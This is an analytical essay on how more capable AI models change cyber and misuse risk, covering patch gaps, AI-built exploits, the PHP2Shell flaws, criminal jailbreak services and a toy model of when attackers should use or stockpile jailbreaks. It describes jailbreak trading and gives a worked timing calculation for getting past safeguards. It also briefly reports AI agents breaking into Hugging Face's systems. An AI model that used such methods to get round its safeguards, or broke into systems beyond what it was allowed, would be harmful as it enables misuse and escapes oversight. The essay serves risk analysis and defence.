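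Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently, each finding the same share x. Attackers can use only the flaws they find and the defenders miss, an expected 100 × x(1 − x). At first, both sides find few flaws and rarely the same ones, so more searching gives attackers more flaws to use. Later, the defenders have found nearly all the flaws, so few remain for attackers to use.

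That assumes everyone installs every fix. If only half of users do, flaws the defenders have found remain usable against the other half, and the average number of usable flaws per user becomes 100 × x(1 − x/2).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs the fixes | Usable flaws if half of users do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

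In the last column, defenders find the same share of flaws as attackers at every stage, but the number of usable flaws keeps rising towards 50. In this model, more searching by both sides eventually helps the average user only if more than half of users install each fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organisations slow to adopt new technology, similarly argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result holds only if companies invest in defence.

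Real searches are not independent either. Two teams using similar models may well find the same flaws, which favours whichever side searches first. A fix can also help attackers, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can learn where the flaw was. The danger is greatest in the patch gap, the time between when a fix becomes public and when users install it.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested how well models turn security fixes into attacks. Claude Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. It also built eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, where it couldn't see the source code. Anthropic's publicly available models, with their safeguards off, could also build attacks, but fewer. In these tests, a more capable model gives an attacker more usable attacks, though only against people who haven't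 yet installed the fixes.

### Early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and gave selected organisations access to it through Project Glasswing. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, describes Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, as an effort to find and fix flaws before open-weight models gained the same abilities. If defenders search with these tools before attackers get them, many of the flaws the tools could find will already have been fixed.

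Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also had access to the model. It fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and Mozilla's improved methods for directing them and filtering their output. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Previously, the company had hoped only to make attacks on Firefox too expensive for almost everyone.

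The number of fixes doesn't show how close Mozilla is to winning, because we don't know how many flaws remain. Finding 40 flaws helps a great deal in the example with 100, but if the program has 10,000, finding 400 leaves 9,600. A better test would be whether later models find fewer flaws in the same code with the same amount of searching.

Even Firefox has a patch gap, a period when Mozilla has published a security fix in its code but hasn't yet sent it to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned such unshipped fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Because GLM-5.3 is open-weight, an attacker wouldn't have needed to jailbreak a closed model. Mozilla could shorten the gap by shipping fixes sooner or publishing the code later, and Anthropic likewise advises defenders to install fixes faster.

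Developers of open-weight models can give defenders early access too, though only for a limited time. Z.ai said it would delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to find many flaws, but the PHP case shows that fixing even one can take much longer.

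### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. One of them had come up in a 2024 security audit. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the maintainers knew of no way to exploit it like that and worried that a fix would break other software, so work on it kept stalling.

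The security company Calif reported the flaws on 11 August 2026 after audits with AI tools, and had a working attack showing they were dangerous. OpenAI and two other security companies also found the flaws, which suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found them too. The maintainers made the fix their top priority but still took ten weeks to release it.

Much of that time went into coordination. The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the versions people install. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, reports that the maintainers also worked with firewall companies, so that filters could protect sites before their owners installed the fix. The plan partly failed at the end, when rumours spread, Calif published a revealing video by mistake, and one distributor released the fix more than six hours early.

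The first attempts came even earlier, on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) suspects that highly skilled attackers were responsible and had either stolen details of the flaws or found the flaws independently.

Less skilled attackers seem to have had little success at first. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses sending attack requests in the first five days, but from Friday to Sunday the number of new addresses stayed at about 130 a day. No public attack program worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation. Alspach's *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports that by 27 October the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed some exploitation, but researchers had not seen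 the mass attacks many had feared.

Defenders succeeded here, but partly through luck. Whittaker credits the coordinated release and notes that the flaws were hard to exploit. The same attackers might have done far more with an easier flaw or a better model. Criminals also have little reason to publish a working program, so the lack of a public one is only weak evidence that they had none.

The danger didn't end in October either. Greig cites a Cisco Talos estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a fix. In the example with 100 flaws, more searching by both sides stops helping the average user at that proportion. Filters can protect some of the unfixed servers, so the actual risk may be lower. But OffSeq, which tracks security threats, later listed millions of servers as still vulnerable and reported confirmed attacks, including some on security devices made by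 Palo Alto Networks. An attacker who couldn't exploit the flaws in October can try again with next year's model, and many of the same servers may still be vulnerable.

### Where defences are slow to change

Even within computing, some defenders can respond faster than others. A browser maker can send a fix straight to its users, while a PHP fix passes through several organisations first. The security practitioner Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old routers and office equipment, although these devices are at low risk if they aren't exposed to the internet.

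Organisations differ as much as software does. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that the same tools can stop many more attacks. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face employs AI specialists and most hospitals do not.

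Biology is harder for defenders because a design for a treatment protects nobody until someone has tested it, manufactured it and given it to people. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model had helped to develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Early access to a better model helps defenders less in biology than in software, because six months is long enough to repair thousands of software flaws but usually too short to develop a new drug. Until a treatment is available, people's main protection is the difficulty of carrying out the attack.

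However, damage doesn't always grow with capability, even where defences are weak. Kapoor and colleagues found few plausible defences against fake sexual images, but the models that make such images could already run on a phone in 2024. A far more capable model may add little to the harm each image does, because the older models are good enough.

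## Fixed skill, but changing numbers, tools and timing

Attackers whose skill never changes can still become more dangerous, because their numbers, the tools they can get from others, and the timing of their attacks can all change. A burglar who never learns to pick a lock can buy a copied key, or wait until the house contains something worth stealing. Those valuables may also attract more burglars.

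### Finding a jailbreak and using one

Davies's team found that experts can take hours to find a new jailbreak for a well-defended model. Using one may only require copying it. If an expert shares a jailbreak, the recipient's chance of getting past the safeguards depends on the expert's skill until the developer fixes the weakness.

A Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim went from sharing jailbreaks to selling a service built on them in about three months. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) reports that Trim joined a crime forum on 13 March 2026 and posted a free guide to six ways of getting Claude Opus to write malicious software. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the post to 31 March. Trim claimed to make a living from these methods and hoped sharing them would earn the forum's trust.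 On 21 June, Trim returned with an automated service that scans websites for weaknesses. It combines a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 with the open-weight model GLM-5 and 14 ordinary scanning tools, and Trim advertised a finished report in under ten minutes.

The guide's readers still had to apply the methods themselves and respond when the model refused. The service does both for its customers, who seem to need only a website address. If Trim replaces the model behind the service with a better one, customers gain its extra ability without learning anything.

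Neither account shows that the service caused anyone a loss. Trim was offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for partners to help make money from it, so the business may barely have begun. Most of the details come from Trim's own advertising, and Maor works for a company that sells network security.

Other sellers offer something similar. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) reports that researchers found a subscription chatbot marketed to criminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. The service appears in Google's search results and has a public price list. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes another subscription service, which the security company Sophos found could write malicious software.

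Some of these products are fakes. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports on a study of the leaked source code of one "hacker AI". The product was an ordinary open-weight model from Mistral with instructions to pretend it had no restrictions. The advertised hacking functions didn't exist, and the model mostly retold public articles about security. Buyers who lack the skill to find a jailbreak may also be unable to recognise this kind of fraud.

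Criminals can also buy access to the ordinary models and supply the jailbreak themselves. ifeng's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence team, describes a growing underground trade in access to AI. Some sellers offer discounts of up to 97%, enough to cut a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some also promise a free replacement login if the developer bans the first account, so a ban does little to stop their customers.

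An attacker can also use one model to break into another. More capable models are better at this, so *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* warns that improving open-weight models endanger existing systems. By its formula, an attacking model that scores 0.85 on the academic test would succeed with about 17% of requests against a target scoring 0.90. If later versions of the two models score 0.90 and 0.935, the gap on the paper's scale is nearly the same, so the attacking model still succeeds with about 17% of requests, and the person running it needs no more skill than before. These scores lie outside the range of attackers tested, but the calculation shows why a forecast about unaided humans may not apply to humans who use such software.

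### Why stronger models may attract more attackers

Many people who could misuse a model don't, because the likely reward isn't worth the effort and risk. Suppose 1,000 people could misuse a model, and the smallest average reward that would tempt each of them is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. If an attempt brings in $100 on average, 100 of them will try. If a better model raises the average to $300, 300 will try. If damage is proportional to the attackers' takings, expected damage rises ninefold, because there are three times as many attempts and each does three times as much damage on average.

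Likewise, if better safeguards cut the chance of success to a third of what it was and nothing else changes, two-thirds of the attackers give up and expected damage falls to a ninth. In this example, changes in the number of attackers magnify the combined effect of changes in the chance of success and the damage per success, but don't reverse it. The growth condition therefore still shows whether expected damage rises or falls.

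Newcomers may also differ from the people already involved. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that many people with strong security skills currently ignore jailbreaking because models are too weak for their purposes. If they start once models improve, the average attacker will become more skilled even though no individual has learned anything. Ready-made services lower the average, since they let in people who could never have found a jailbreak themselves. A change in the typical attacker's success rate is therefore poor evidence about what any one attacker can do.

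There is some evidence of new attackers, but little that could be used to count them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks. If the reports are true, an organisation with a strong motive now thinks jailbreaking models is worth the effort. But its members aren't fixed-skill attackers, because the training is meant to improve their skill.

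People who show interest may also never pay. More than 4,000 people registered with the fake service that Kommersant describes, but only about 200 paid for it. The growing trade that Hultquist sees could come from more attackers or from the same attackers buying more.

### When it pays to wait

An attacker with a working jailbreak also has to decide when to use it. Using it now may expose it, and the developer can then fix the weakness. Waiting is also risky because the developer may improve its filters anyway, someone else may report the same jailbreak, or the jailbreak may fail on later models. But if it still works, the attacker can use it on a more capable model.

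The toy model in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, introduced earlier, can be used to find the best delay. A jailbreak has a half-life of h months and gains one unit of value every τ months, the time in which capability doubles. One that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. If using it immediately is worth 1, waiting Δ months is worth

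U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

At the best delay, waiting slightly longer neither raises nor lowers the expected value, so the derivative is zero:

U′(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × [1/τ − (ln 2 / h)(1 + Δ/τ)] = 0

The power of two is never zero, so the bracket must be. This gives 1 + Δ/τ = h / (τ ln 2), and the best delay is

Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ

If the result is negative, the attacker does best to use the jailbreak at once. At any moment, waiting reduces the expected value by a share ln 2 / h per month and increases it by a share 1 / (τ + Δ) per month. The first share is constant, while the second shrinks because each new unit is a smaller part of a growing total. The attacker does best to wait until the two are equal.

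The essay uses 4.3 months for τ, based on METR (2026), which estimated that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 131 days since 2023. The table shows the best delay for different half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value (immediate use = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about a day | 99% | 1.0 |
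| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 |
| 60 months | 82.3 months | 39% | 7.8 |

With a half-life of a year, an attacker should wait about 13 months, which yields on average 1.9 times the value of immediate use. However, 53% of those who wait that long end up with nothing, while the others get about four times that value. The last row uses a half-life of five years because Ablon and Bogart, whom the essay cites, estimated that undisclosed software flaws typically survive that long, but nobody has shown that jailbreaks last nearly as long.

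The best delay depends more on how long jailbreaks last than on how fast models improve. With a jailbreak half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 14.3 months if capability doubles every three months and 9.3 months if it doubles every eight. The right value of τ is uncertain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that progress is getting harder to measure.

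The assumption that value grows by one unit at a time matters much more. If value instead doubles whenever capability does, then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × 2^(Δ/τ) = 2^(Δ(1/τ − 1/h))

This grows without limit whenever h is greater than τ. With h = 12 and τ = 4.3, the expected value doubles every 6.7 months, so waiting another month always increases it. Waiting never increases it if h is less than τ. Taken literally, unlimited growth would mean that the attacker never attacks. In practice, something would have to stop the growth, such as a limit on how much the victims have to lose.

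### Reasons to strike early

Rivals may find the same jailbreak. Suppose it would have a half-life of 12 months if only one group used it. If four groups use it, the half-life falls to three months, and an attacker's best delay falls from 13 months to about a day. Each group then has a reason to strike before the others.

How likely this is depends on how hard the jailbreak was to find. On the two weakly defended models that Timm and colleagues tested, finding a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $300 or less. Saving such a jailbreak makes little sense, since others can easily find it and its owner can cheaply find another. A jailbreak for one of the two models that withstood their tests would be rarer and more worth saving. Software flaws can stay secret for a long time. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites research in which people independently rediscovered only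 3–5% of known flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years.

A rival who finds a jailbreak and wants it fixed may be unable to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Poor reporting channels can make jailbreaks last longer, which gives attackers more reason to wait before using them. But a developer that ignores reports may also fail to notice attacks, in which case an attacker loses little by using the jailbreak now and again later.

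Many criminals are also impatient, and someone who needs money this week won't wait at all. Suppose a more patient criminal values money a year from now at half its present worth. Combined with a 12-month half-life for the jailbreak, this has the same effect as a half-life of six months. The best delay falls from 13 months to 4.4, and the expected gain from waiting falls from 90% to about 20%.

The toy model also assumes that the attacker can use the jailbreak only once. Axelrod and Iliev drop that assumption in their model of when to use a secret way into a computer system. They distinguish its persistence, the chance that it still works next year if nobody uses it, from its stealth, the chance that it still works next year if somebody does. Using it therefore reduces the chance that it works next year only by the difference between persistence and stealth.

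Their distinction applies, for example, to a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months. If it goes unused for a year, it has a 50% chance of still working and would then be worth 3.79 units, so waiting has an expected value of about 1.9 units. Using it now brings in one unit. If it then had a 40% chance of working a year later, the two uses together would have an expected value of about 2.5 units. Waiting is better only if the first use would cut the jailbreak's chance of surviving the year from 50% to below about 24%. An attacker who uses it quietly and rarely may keep the chance above that level, but one who sells it to hundreds of strangers probably can't.

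Axelrod and Iliev find that attackers gain from waiting when the stakes are occasionally very high, as they are for states. For criminals who profit from stolen card details, the stakes hardly change, so they should use any exploit they have as soon and for as long as possible. This conclusion applies to jailbreaks only if a better model wouldn't increase the criminals' takings. Attackers who retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals have even less reason to wait, because misusing one model doesn't stop them from doing the same to its successor.

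The little direct evidence available suggests that attackers don't save jailbreaks for later. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports that one day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a forum user claimed to have got past its instructions. Others were offering jailbreaks for Claude models in a public chat channel. These claims are unproven, but people saving jailbreaks would have no reason to advertise them. Trim also gave six methods away.

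Anyone stockpiling jailbreaks would keep quiet about it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody is doing it. The essay calls it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling them, by analogy with stockpiled software flaws, but gives no example.

### How to read low damage so far

In most of the recorded cases, investigators couldn't establish large financial losses. If this is because safeguards work or because attackers can't turn a model's help into money, there is some reason to expect low damage from the next model too. There is almost none if it is because people who could do more harm haven't started yet or are waiting for a better model.

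Suppose 100 attackers each have a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months, and using it now would do one unit of damage. If they all use it immediately, they do 100 units of damage. If they all wait 13 months, about 47 of the jailbreaks still work and each does about four units, for a total of about 190. Someone who saw no damage in the first year would have concluded that the safeguards were working.

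Expert tests are less open to this mistake than crime records, because professional testers have no reason to save a jailbreak for later. AISI's experts have broken into every system they tested, so secret jailbreaks would not be surprising. But expert tests can also miss some of the best attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that skilled outsiders may already be avoiding developers' reward programmes, which forbid participants to discuss what they find.

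The criminals whose records investigators have recovered also don't seem to have been waiting for stronger models. The amateur who breached 14 companies used models at least a generation old, and BabidiGhost used a small, cheap one. These cases are better evidence about impatient amateurs than about well-funded groups, which have more reason to wait and are less likely to leave their records on an open server.
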